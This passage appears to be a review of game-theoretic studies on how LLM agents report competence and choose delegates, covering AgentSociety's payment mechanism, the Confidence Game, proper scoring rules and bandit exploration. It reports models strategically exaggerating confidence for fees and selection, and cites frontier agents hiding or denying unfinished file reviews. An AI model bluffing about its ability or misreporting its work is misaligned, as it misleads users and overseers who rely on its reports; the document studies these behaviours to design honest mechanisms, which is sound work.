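Here f is an increasing function that turns competence into money, and c′₀ is zero. Each agent therefore earns the difference between its own report and the report of the agent before it. The multiplier Iᵢ is 1 if the next agent in the chain reports at least as much competence as agent i. Otherwise it is −α, which turns the payment into a fine. The guru's report is compared with its own true competence instead. In the experiments, α was 100. The guru also receives a fixed base payment for doing the work.

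These signs follow the prompt given to the language models. The paper's printed formula reverses them, which would penalize agents for delegating to more competent neighbours and contradict the paper's proofs.

When every multiplier is 1, the intermediate terms cancel, and the payments add up to the base payment plus f of the guru's reported competence. The user's cost therefore depends on which agent does the work, not on how many intermediaries share the money. The paper describes payment as conditional on success, but the formula has no term for whether the task succeeded.

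When a request has several tasks, the mechanism adds two more fines, one for declaring a link that turns out to be unusable and one for claiming competence on other tasks that the group cannot supply. An agent may report more competence than it has itself if the neighbour it delegates to has disclosed that much and can deliver it.

After the payments, each agent sees its own payoff and decides what competence figure to disclose to each neighbour. It may give different neighbours different figures and attach a private message. Disclosures do not change the payments already made, but they influence how neighbours vote in later rounds.

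### A four-agent example

Suppose there is one task and four agents. H is linked to P, Q and R, which are not linked to one another. Let f(c) = c and ignore the base payment. P, Q and R each want H's vote, so they raise the figures they disclose to it. H shows each losing neighbour that its offer is too low by disclosing a slightly higher figure to it. P can honestly disclose at most 0.4, and Q at most 0.6. R wins H's vote with 0.61, and H can now offer enough to win the votes of P and Q.

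| Agent | True competence | Votes for | Reports | Votes if it kept its own | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | H | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.60 | H | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0.30 | R | 0.61 | 3 | 0.61 |
| R | 0.80 | itself | 0.80 | 4 | 0.19 |

All four votes reach R, which does the task. Neither P nor Q is critical, because either one would lose to R by one vote to three if it kept its vote. H is critical, because it would beat R by three votes to one if it kept its own vote and those of P and Q. The critical chain is therefore H followed by R. H earns 0.61, R earns 0.8 − 0.61 = 0.19, and the user pays 0.8.

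H is the least competent of the four agents and does none of the work, but it earns more than three times as much as R because the other three can reach one another only through H. If H kept its vote, it would still win, but it would have to do the task itself and could report only 0.3. Delegating raises its payoff from 0.3 to 0.61.

### Why agents disclose just enough

R's best disclosure to H is the lowest competence figure that wins H's vote. If R discloses less than 0.6, H votes for Q and R earns nothing. If R discloses its true competence of 0.8, H can also report 0.8, which leaves no difference for R to collect. Between 0.61 and 0.8, each extra 0.01 that R discloses moves 0.01 of income from R to H.

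Kesari and Kesari show the same pattern in a network of 14 agents, where they varied what one agent with a competence of 0.9 disclosed:

| Competence disclosed | Votes received | Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | no complete path | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no complete path | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | complete path, but it loses | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | wins | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | wins | 0.1 |

Raising disclosure from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the agent's votes from four to nine and halves its pay. Four votes were already enough to win, so the extra five don't benefit the agent.

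The paper's equilibrium theorem generalises this behaviour. An agent keeps its vote if its own competence is at least as high as any its neighbours have disclosed, and otherwise delegates to the neighbour who disclosed the highest. It reports its true competence to the ledger if it keeps its vote, and what it can obtain through its neighbour if it delegates. A less competent agent discloses everything it can offer, while a more competent one discloses only enough to match the neighbour whose vote it wants. In practice, the more competent agent must disclose slightly more than that, because an agent facing a tie keeps its vote.

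According to Kesari and Kesari, each agent's payoff in this equilibrium reflects its marginal contribution. For R, this is roughly its advantage over the best rival, like the winner's gain in a second-price auction. An intermediary like H gains when able agents compete for its vote. If Q left the network, R would need to beat only P's 0.4, so it would disclose 0.41 and earn 0.39, and H's income would fall to 0.41.

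The disclosures give agents incomplete information about who can do what. H learns that R can deliver at least 0.61, but not that the true figure is 0.8. Only the ledger receives R's full competence.

### The delegation theorem and its premises

By the paper's delegation theorem, an agent with a neighbour that has disclosed a higher competence than the agent's own earns at least as much by giving that neighbour its vote as by keeping it, whatever the other agents do. The proof relies on two facts. First, a critical agent would win even if it kept its vote, so it does not lose its place on the winning path by delegating. Second, an agent that delegates may report the competence its neighbour disclosed, whereas an agent that keeps its vote may report only its own, and a higher report earns more because f is increasing.

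The neighbour's disclosed figure may be false. In a variant of the example, R discloses 0.61 but its true competence is 0.25. H delegates and reports 0.61, as before. If R then reports 0.25 to the ledger, H has delegated to an agent that reports less than H does, so H is fined 100 × 0.61 = 61. R loses 0.36. H would have earned 0.3 by keeping its vote, so delegating is worthwhile only if H is about 99.5 per cent sure that R's report will support the figure it disclosed.

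R could instead report 0.61 to the ledger. H then earns 0.61, and the user pays 0.61 for a competence of 0.25. R's fine is zero, because it is 100 times the difference between R's report and H's, and the two reports match. The paper describes such a report as misreporting, but the misreporting fine, as printed, covers only competence on other tasks.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) warns that inflated claims can lead to worse choices of agent. AgentSociety instead gives an able agent an incentive to understate its competence to its neighbours. But the payment rules don't directly fine an agent for overstating its competence to them, and an agent that does so by mistake can cause a large loss for a neighbour that followed the theorem.

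The proof assumes that all agents act rationally, which rules out a neighbour that discloses 0.61 and delivers 0.25. This assumption conflicts with the theorem, which is meant to hold whatever the other agents do. The guarantee for H therefore depends on R's behaviour as well as H's, and R may be a language model.

The theorem's inequality is also weak, so keeping the vote may pay as much as delegating it. P and Q earn nothing whether they delegate to H or keep their votes. H gains from delegating only because it reports a higher figure. If it delegated to R but reported its own 0.3, it would earn 0.3, the same as if it kept its vote. The theorem's claim that keeping the vote is never optimal therefore goes beyond the inequality, because keeping the vote is also optimal when both choices pay the same.

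The proof leaves out the base payment, which only the guru receives. If this payment just covers the cost of doing the task, omitting it changes nothing, but if it exceeds the cost by more than 0.31, H does better by keeping its vote and doing the work badly.

An agent can compare its competence with a neighbour's only if it knows its own, a limitation that Kesari and Kesari acknowledge. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same for newer models, including GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B. If H believed its competence was 0.7, it would keep its vote, report 0.7 and pay a fine of 70.

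### How six language models played

Kesari and Kesari tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini. Each model played as node 2 in a small network whose other nodes were best-response programs. The appendix gives three of these networks, each with a single task.

| Network | Node 2's competence | Its neighbours' competence | Most competent agent |
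|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three agents | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, a neighbour |
| Branching network of six | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7, two links away |
| Line of seven agents | 0.65 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, three links away |

In the line of three, node 2 is in much the same position as H, because it is the least competent agent and the only link between the others. In the network of six, the neighbour with a competence of 0.6 can offer more by itself, but the neighbour with 0.5 can pass on a higher figure from the agent behind it, so node 2 may need to change its vote as information spreads. In the line of seven, node 2 should keep its vote until it receives a figure above 0.65, which only the agent three links away can support.

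The best-response rule uses the figures that neighbours disclosed up to the previous round. An agent compares these figures with its own competence and votes for the agent with the highest, which may be itself. It discloses nothing to the neighbour with the highest figure. It discloses to every other neighbour slightly more than that neighbour has disclosed to it, up to the highest competence it can offer. Kesari and Kesari prove that this rule is a best response in a single round. They do not show that it is the only one, or that it earns the most over many rounds.

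In every round the language model received one prompt for its vote and reported competence and another for its disclosures. Both included its neighbours' figures, a record of its past choices and payments, and its true competence, so it did not have to judge its own ability. The instructions also described much of the best strategy. They said that a rational agent starts with low disclosures, raises them only as far as necessary, and never reports more than the higher of its own competence and what its neighbours offer. The disclosure prompt included a worked numerical example. The results therefore show how well a model applies a strategy that the prompt largely describes, but not whether it could find one from the payment formula.

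The prompt also contained a warning that neighbours would stop trusting an agent that could not deliver what it had disclosed, but the programs' voting rule includes no such reaction. A model that acted on the warning might disclose more cautiously than the rule does.

The table gives the average absolute difference between each model's figures and those of the best-response rule, and the share of votes that matched.

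| Model | Error in reported competence | Error in disclosure | Matching votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.067 | 0.071 | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.069 | 0.067 | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.043 | 0.057 | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.037 | 0.040 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.030 | 0.037 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.033 | 0.041 | 81.0% |

GPT-5-mini came closest to best-response play in delegation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in reporting and disclosure. Absolute error doesn't show the direction of a departure, but Kesari and Kesari describe the direction of some departures based on individual runs. GPT-5-mini and both Gemini models shared useful information but disclosed too much in the more complex networks, which gives away income. Llama 3.1 8B kept its vote when it should have delegated, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini sometimes delegated irrationally, and all three failed to obtain payoffs.

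If only one choice counted as correct, a model that voted at random would match between 20 and 33 per cent of the time in the three published networks, and even the weakest models probably did better. Kesari and Kesari give neither the number of rounds nor confidence intervals for these tests. All six percentages are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which would fit 300 votes per model. If each model did cast 300 votes, the three weakest differ by at most four votes, which is too few to rank them.

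The paper distinguishes decision-level from trajectory-level divergence, but its table gives only one score for each type of choice, which makes the delegation results hard to interpret. Kesari and Kesari describe GPT-5-mini and the Gemini models as delegating rationally, yet between 19 and 35 per cent of their votes did not match. A model that discloses too much in one round changes the figures it receives in later rounds. Its next vote may be right for the new situation but differ from the vote in a run with only programs. In other rounds, two votes may have paid the same. The published scores do not separate these cases from mistakes that cost money.

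The errors in reported competence are just as hard to convert into lost payoff. Suppose R's true competence is 0.62 and it has disclosed 0.61. If H reports 0.58, H loses 0.03. If H reports 0.64, it claims more than R disclosed and pays a fine of 64. Both reports are 0.03 away from the best response of 0.61, so they add the same amount to the average error.

A model can also match the programs' votes without working out the payoffs, by choosing the neighbour with the highest number. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may use a similar shortcut, which would partly explain the excess delegation in the first of the voting experiments mentioned earlier. A voter who sees 55 per cent for herself and 70 per cent for an expert naturally compares the two, and may overlook that others will delegate too. To test this, Mooers and colleagues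 ran a second experiment without the numbers, in which people judged the direction of moving dots, and delegation remained very common. Relying on the comparison is a mistake in their games because the group loses independent votes, but it gives the best response in AgentSociety, so the delegation score doesn't show whether a model is using the shortcut or understands the mechanism.

The published networks leave other situations untested. All three are trees, with only one route between any two agents, so a figure cannot circle back to an agent and appear to be new information. In two of the three, node 2 is less competent than its best neighbour, so its main job is to pass on information about other agents' competence, rather than to limit what it discloses about its own. The language model's neighbours were all programs that never disclosed a figure they could not support, which protected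 the model from the fine of 61 in the example. All six models tested have since been superseded, and their successors may play differently.

### Performance on real tasks

When every agent follows the written rule, the mechanism tends to find able agents. Kesari and Kesari simulated 17 such agents for 50 rounds in each of 100 random networks. The competence delivered to users rose towards the highest available, and payments to intermediaries also rose.

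They then built networks around real models and set each agent's competence to its model's accuracy on a training portion of the questions. The tests covered academic questions (MMLU-Pro), a mix of reasoning and instruction-following problems (Open LLM Leaderboard v2) and software repairs (SWE-bench). The last column of the table below shows how a router would perform if it always chose the best model for each type of task.

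| Test | AgentSociety | Best single model | Best model for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.5% | 75.7% | 78.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 65.5% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench, stronger agents | 73.4% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| SWE-bench, weaker agents | 56.4% | 50.8% | 58.7% |
| Requests with four tasks | 70.0% | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The advantage over the best single model grew with the number of tasks in a request, from 3.3 percentage points for two tasks to 7.1 for four. It also depended on good estimates of competence. When Kesari and Kesari estimated competence from 10 per cent of the leaderboard questions instead of 30 per cent, the mechanism's score fell from 65.5 to 61.7 per cent. They chose weaker models with complementary strengths because the leading models ranked almost identically across the available tests, so choosing between them would gain little.

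These comparisons show that choosing among specialised models can beat using one model for everything. They do not isolate the benefit of votes and payments, because a central program with the same accuracy figures could send each task to the model with the highest accuracy. The test with several tasks per request also ran much like the simulation, using recorded answers from real models and a written rule for delegation and disclosure. Its gains are therefore evidence of how the mechanism performs under best-response play, but not of how it performs when language models choose the strategies.

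## Reporting one's own ability to win a task

Without fines like those in AgentSociety's ledger, an agent that earns a fee whenever it is chosen has reason to exaggerate its competence. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes this problem in open networks, where agents hire one another based on advertised skills and cannot see each other's true ability. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies how much an agent exaggerates when it risks only its reputation.

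### The game

A user has a task that she can do herself or delegate to an AI agent. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, at an effort of e. If she delegates, she pays a fee c, which is lower than e, and the agent may fail. A completed task is worth r to her. Doing it herself is therefore worth r − e, and delegating to an agent that succeeds with probability ρ is worth rρ − c. Delegating is the better choice if

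ρ > 1 − (e − c)/r

In the experiments, r is 1, e is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 if the task is easy for it and 0.15 if the task is hard. Delegating is worth 0.75 to the user if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, compared with 0.5 for doing the task herself. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard. It reports either high or low confidence, and it receives the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

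The game has two rounds. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report earns it more. Agents also differ in ability, with 80 per cent of tasks being easy for an able agent and 20 per cent for a less able one. The user starts with a probability that the agent is honest and another that it is able, and updates both by the rules of probability.

The delegator sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task. An agent with a hard task can therefore report low, which forgoes the fee but hides that it would probably have failed. Or it can bluff by reporting high, which earns the fee but carries an 85 per cent chance of a failure that may lose her trust.

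### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Suppose the user expects every report to be true, so she delegates after a high report and does the task herself after a low one. In the second round, a strategic agent with a hard task will bluff, because bluffing earns it 0.1, telling the truth earns it nothing, and there is no later round in which the bluff could hurt it.

If the user expects honesty, a strategic agent has no reason to be honest in the first round, even for the sake of its reputation. A user who believes every high report will attribute a failure to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time, so she learns nothing from it about the agent's honesty or ability. The report itself does affect her view of the agent's ability, because able agents get more easy tasks. If she initially thinks the agent is 50 per cent likely to be able, a high report raises this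 to 80 per cent and a low report lowers it to 20 per cent. Bluffing therefore earns the agent the fee now and a better reputation than a low report would.

The first-round result depends on a rule for choosing among equilibria. The second round can have several, including some in which the user rejects every report even though she and the agent would both be better off if she delegated after high ones. Arghal and colleagues exclude these. If such equilibria were allowed, the user could reject every second-round report after a high first-round report, but still trust the agent after a low one. If the two rounds count equally, the agent would then earn one fee whichever report it sends first, so honest reporting could be an equilibrium, although the agent would gain nothing by being honest.

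### Full and partial inflation

In the second round, if the user delegates only after high reports, every strategic agent reports high. Delegating is still worthwhile for her if at least 64 per cent of high reports come from easy tasks. If her beliefs about the agent imply a lower share, she rejects every report, so the agent's report doesn't matter.

In the first round, the agent's choice depends on the weights it gives the first fee (δ) and the second (1 − δ). A bluff earns δ × 0.1 now. If a failure would end the user's trust, the bluff also has an 85 per cent chance of losing (1 − δ) × 0.1 later. Bluffing on every hard task, which Arghal and colleagues call full inflation, is therefore worthwhile if δ is greater than 0.85 × (1 − δ), which is true when δ is above about 0.46.

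The table gives the equilibrium for a user who is initially willing to trust a high report and who delegates only after one.

| Agent's reputation | What happens to trust after a bluff | How often a strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | survives even a failure | always |
| Fragile | survives a success but not a failure | always if δ is above 0.46, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | is lost whatever the outcome | always if δ is above 0.5, otherwise sometimes |

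In equilibrium, a patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs some of the time. Bluffing every time would risk too much. But if the agent were always honest, the user would excuse every failure, and the agent could then bluff without hurting its reputation.

Suppose the user thinks the agent is 90 per cent likely to be honest but only 10 per cent likely to be able. The paper's formula then gives a bluffing rate of about 14 per cent, at which a failure leaves the user exactly undecided about trusting the agent again. If δ is 0.25, she trusts it again with probability 0.61, and the agent expects a payoff of 0.075 whether it bluffs or tells the truth. A more patient agent bluffs just as often, but the user trusts it again after a failure more often. For some other starting beliefs, a low report leaves her undecided instead, and the bluffing rate is higher.

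### How often a language model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, play the strategic, able agent. They combined 25 pairs of user beliefs with four values of δ to make 100 situations, and in each one they asked the model about an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. The prompt gave the model its true probability of success, so it did not have to judge its own ability. The model had to state the payoff it expected from each report in each round, then choose a report.

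The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks and 98.3 per cent of easy ones. The next table compares its bluffing rates with the equilibrium.

| Situation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation, model | 55.0% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Robust reputation, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation, model | 57.2% | 58.9% | 53.3% | 68.9% |
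| Fragile reputation, equilibrium (average) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 100% |

When δ was 0.65, the equilibrium bluffing rate was 100 per cent for every user willing to trust the agent, but the model bluffed only 71.6 per cent of the time. With a fragile reputation and a lower δ, the equilibrium rate ranged from 14 to 93 per cent depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52 and 62 per cent. The model therefore bluffed too little in some situations and too much in others, even though its average rate was close to the equilibrium average.

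The model's bluffing rate was roughly flat up to δ = 0.45, then rose by 12 percentage points with a fragile reputation and 16 with a robust one. Only the rise with a fragile reputation fits the equilibrium, because an agent with a robust reputation should bluff every time, whatever the value of δ.

The 56 per cent figure measures how often the model exaggerated when it had both permission and a reason to mislead. The prompt called it "STRATEGIC", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its payoff. The figure does not show how often the model would exaggerate without these instructions.

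### Why the model bluffed less than it should have

The model mostly acted on the payoffs it stated. In 2,746 answers, it stated a higher payoff for one report than for the other, and it sent the higher-payoff report 95.2 per cent of the time. In the other 1,253 answers, the two payoffs were equal. The 95.2 per cent figure shows only that the model's choices usually followed from its own numbers, not that those numbers were right.

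The model's expectations were often wrong. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's stated payoffs implied a delegation probability of only 0.678. The model also overestimated the risk to its reputation. With a robust reputation, an agent with a hard task is sure of the second fee, but the model expected to receive only 44 per cent of it on average, whichever report it sent. When Arghal and colleagues put the model's second-round estimates into the theory's decision rule, the rule predicted that bluffing would rise by 17 percentage points with a robust reputation, close to the unexpected 16-point rise in the data.

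These count as errors only for the simulated user, who applies the rules of probability exactly and cares only about the current round. The prompt described her this way, so the model could in principle have worked out what she would do. A real person might well hesitate after a high report, in which case an agent that expected some hesitation would be more accurate. A user who thought ahead might also delegate a doubtful task to learn about the agent, which would change the risk of bluffing.

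To calculate how much the model's mistakes reduced its payoff, Arghal and colleagues used a different prompt, which required the model to state how likely the user was to delegate. The model earned 0.0135 less per decision than it would have with best response, a loss of 18.1 per cent. Wrong beliefs about the user caused 39 per cent of this loss, and failure to act on the stated beliefs caused 61 per cent. With the main prompt, the model nearly always acted on its stated payoffs, so the 18.1 per cent figure can't be applied to the main results. The source of the errors seems to depend on what the model has to write down.

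The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt. Across five prompts that used the same 100 situations, it ranged from 56 per cent with the main prompt to 86 per cent. It was 83 per cent when the prompt described the user's reasoning but asked only for a report.

All of these results come from one model, which OpenAI and others have since surpassed. Newer models do misreport how thoroughly they have done a task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. When a model had not opened every file, it hid or denied this in its final response 80.4 per cent of the time. But those responses described work already done and earned no fee, so they are not evidence of how the same models would play the Confidence Game.

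### Honest mistakes and strategic exaggeration

Outside such a game, an inflated report may be an honest mistake. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to estimate their chances of solving 93 software tasks, with no stated reward for a high figure. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates averaged 92.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5's 76.5 per cent and GPT-5.2's 63.2 per cent, but each of the three solved 80.6 per cent of the tasks. To detect strategic exaggeration, an experimenter therefore needs to compare the reports a model gives with and without an incentive to exaggerate, as well as comparing its reports with its results.

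Arghal and colleagues did this with 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They asked gpt-oss-120b each question both on its own and as part of the game, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers. This time the model had to estimate its own chance of being right, and it could report any confidence from 0 to 1.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
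| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only a little over a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. Accuracy did not recover when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed an instruction to reason. The doubling by itself is therefore weak evidence of strategic exaggeration.

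The loss of information is clearer. The model's confidence differed half as much between right and wrong answers in the game as its plain confidence did, and 56 per cent of its reports in the game were exactly 1. When its plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65 per cent of the time. Some of those reports might have risen anyway, because an unusually low first estimate tends to be followed by a higher one.

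In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also asked models to report their confidence again with no incentive, as a control. They ran groups of six agents on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a coordinator selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence. When selection brought a benefit, average confidence was 0.218 higher than in the neutral repeat, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents raised their reports past the cutoff for selection. Strategic exaggeration therefore also occurs in models other than gpt-oss-120b and in settings other than the Confidence Game.

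### What the user loses

Suppose half of all tasks are easy. If every report is true, the user delegates the easy ones and gains 0.25 on each, or 0.125 per task on average. If the agent instead sends high reports at the average rates of gpt-oss-120b, a user who believes them gains 0.123 per task from the easy tasks and loses 0.126 from the hard ones, so she would do slightly better without the agent.

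A user who knows the agent's bluffing rate does little better. She can work out that a high report now means a 59.6 per cent chance of success, just below her threshold of 60 per cent, so her best response is to reject every report. This reduces her loss by 0.003 per task. That part of the loss, which she can avoid by allowing for the agent's bluffs, is *exploitation*. The remaining 0.125 is *destroyed information*, which she cannot recover however well she understands the agent, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough to be useful.

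Arghal and colleagues made this calculation for all 100 situations over two rounds, with a mix of honest and strategic agents that matched the user's beliefs. A user who took reports at face value lost 68 per cent of the gains she would have made from honest reports. Destroyed information accounted for 71 per cent of this loss and exploitation for 29 per cent. Destroyed information's share rose from 59 per cent when the user thought honesty least likely to 95 per cent when she thought it most likely. A user who rightly trusts most agents will usually delegate after a high report anyway, so knowing that a few of them bluff rarely changes her decision.

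If every agent is strategic, the trusting user loses 562 per cent of the possible gains when no agents are able, and 36 per cent when all of them are. She is better off without the agents unless at least 64 per cent are able. Knowing how often agents bluff can hurt a user who underestimates their ability, because she rejects reports she should accept.

About two thirds of the 68 per cent loss comes from the second round, which the experiment did not include. The calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in that round, as they would in equilibrium. A trusting user could gain the same amount in each round, so the published figures imply that she loses about 46 per cent of it in round one, because of the model's measured behaviour, and about 90 per cent in round two, because of the assumed behaviour.

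The model's departure from full inflation therefore left a trusting user much better off. It underestimated how readily she would delegate, so it gave up fees and misled her less often. If it had estimated this accurately and acted on the estimate, it would have bluffed more wherever bluffing was safe, and she would have lost more. Equilibrium play would have been more honest only in some situations with a fragile reputation, such as the one where the equilibrium bluffing rate is 14 per cent, which is lower than the model's.

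### Paying for accuracy

An agent that is better at best-responding helps the user only if the mechanism rewards honest reports. In the Confidence Game, the fee does not depend on the outcome. An obvious remedy is to add a *proper score*, a payment that is highest on average when an agent reports the probability it believes. One such score is 1 − (r − y)², where r is now the reported probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

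Zhou and colleagues found that a proper score reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it. The average rise in confidence fell from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff, because a small exaggeration lowers the expected score only slightly. An agent that believes its chance is 0.58 and needs to report 0.60 to be selected loses only 0.02² = 0.0004 in expected score, so it gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more than that.

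In a later test, the models had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. When the payment rule added only the proper score, 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff. This suggests that better calculation made the models exaggerate more, although this test and the earlier one may not be strictly comparable. When the rule also subtracted the benefit of being selected, honesty became the best response, and only 2.1 per cent crossed. A version that also charged agents for displacing others reduced this to 0.8 per cent.

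To subtract the benefit of being selected, the designer must know what selection is worth to the agent and be able to take that value away. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose a solution that only requires knowing the value. The user keeps the proper score but raises the minimum report she requires, so that only suitable agents find it worthwhile to exaggerate enough to meet it.

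Suppose the user wants agents with a competence of at least 0.6, and approval is worth 0.04 to an agent, in the same units as the score. She approves any agent that reports at least 0.8. An agent with a competence of 0.6 loses 0.2² = 0.04 by reporting 0.8, so it just breaks even. An agent with a competence of 0.5 would lose 0.09, so it does not exaggerate. An agent with a competence of 0.7 loses only 0.01, so it exaggerates and wins approval. The user therefore approves exactly the agents she wants, even though many reports are false.

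This method relies on agents exaggerating their competence as much as best response requires. If a language model underestimates the value of approval, as gpt-oss-120b underestimated its chance of being hired, it may report its true competence of 0.7 instead of exaggerating. The user would then reject an agent she should have approved.

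## Choosing which agent to delegate to

A delegator that cannot rely on agents' reports of their own competence can judge the agents by their results instead. But it sees an agent's results only by giving it work, and a stronger agent could have done every task that goes to a weak agent as a test.

### The value of trying a peer again

Choosing which agent to delegate to is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and each play earns something and reveals something about the machine. For a delegator, the machines are its peers. *Exploitation* means choosing the peer with the best record so far, and *exploration* means choosing a different one to learn more about it.

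Suppose peer A has a competence of 0.6 and peer B has 0.5. Without access to either figure, the delegator follows a *greedy* strategy, giving each peer two tasks and then always choosing the one with the higher observed success rate. If A fails both of its tasks and B succeeds in at least one, the delegator never returns to A, because A's rate stays at 0 and B's can fall but never reach 0. The chance of this is 0.4² × 0.75, or 12 per cent. The delegator then averages 0.1 fewer successes on every later task than it would by choosing A.

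The *upper-confidence-bound* rule (UCB) prevents this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In each round, it chooses the peer with the highest value of

observed success rate + c × √(log t / n)

Here t is the round number, n is the number of tasks that peer has done, and c sets the weight on exploration. The bonus shrinks as a peer does more tasks and slowly grows while the peer is idle. If c = 1, a delegator with the same unlucky start returns to A in round 11 when B's next six tasks alternate between success and failure.

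| | A's record | B's record | A's score | B's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.90 | 1.40 | B |
| Round 11 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 1.09 | 1.05 | A |

UCB is a learning rule, not an equilibrium strategy or an exact best response. A best response would depend on the delegator's prior beliefs about its peers and on how many tasks remained. For example, exploration has no value on the last task. Chu and Huang likewise point out that how far to rely on an unreliable partner depends on the tasks still to come as well as on the evidence so far. Luck also limits every strategy. If A and B each did 25 tasks, B's record would match or beat A's more than a quarter of the time.

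### Two peers and 50 tasks

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 choose between two peers. In each of 30 runs, a model delegated 50 simple arithmetic questions one at a time, choosing for each between a peer with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly and a peer with a 0.5 probability. Before each choice, the prompt listed how many questions each peer had received and how many it had answered correctly. The prompt also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored, but not the number of questions left.

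All three models tended to send almost every question to one peer. The better peer usually received close to 0 or close to 50 questions in a run, whereas under UCB the counts clustered towards the high end. The models often settled on the weaker peer within a few rounds and never switched.

How much an agent loses by settling early depends on the gap between the peers' competence. Sending everything to the weaker peer loses an average of 5 correct answers out of an expected 30. When Choi and colleagues gave both peers a competence of 0.5, the models were still polarised, but they lost nothing because either choice was a best response. The largest losses came from Qwen2.5-7B, which often sent nearly all questions to a peer with a competence of 0.1 when the other had 0.5, losing about 20 correct answers. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several settings, although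 it also often committed to one peer. It is the newest model in this test, so the result may not hold for its successors.

A further experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacked a strategy or could not carry one out, using peers with competences of 0.6 and 0.4. In 50 per cent of runs with the ordinary prompt, the model chose the weaker peer in most of the last ten rounds. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23.3 per cent. When a calculator supplied the scores, it fell to zero, the same as for UCB itself. The model could therefore act on the scores but not reliably compute them.

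Making a model's choices more random does not fix its tendency to explore too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models explored too little in two similar games, and that raising the temperature changed their surface behaviour but not their underlying strategy. Random variation sends tasks to a peer whether or not there is more to learn about it, while the upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus favours the peer that has been tried less often.

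Models are better at identifying a reliable peer from a record they are given than at deciding whom to test to build that record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models that received a history of their peers' work on MMLU-Pro questions identified the most reliable peer more than 90 per cent of the time. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than 85 per cent of the time. The models in the two-peer experiment went wrong in deciding whom to test, a decision these models did not have to make.

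### Handing the choice to an algorithm

Choi and colleagues propose having an algorithm, rather than the language model, choose which peer to consult. In their method, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), each model answers a question, reads the answer of a peer chosen by the algorithm, and then revises its own. The agents consult one another instead of handing over whole tasks, but they face the same problem of learning which peer is useful.

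MACE is a *contextual* bandit algorithm, meaning that it takes the current situation into account as well as each peer's record. For each agent and possible peer, it computes a list of nine numbers, x. These describe how much the peer's last answer differs from the agent's, how unusual that answer is within the group, how well consulting the peer has worked before, and how far the discussion has gone. It predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·x, and chooses the peer with the highest value of

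θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

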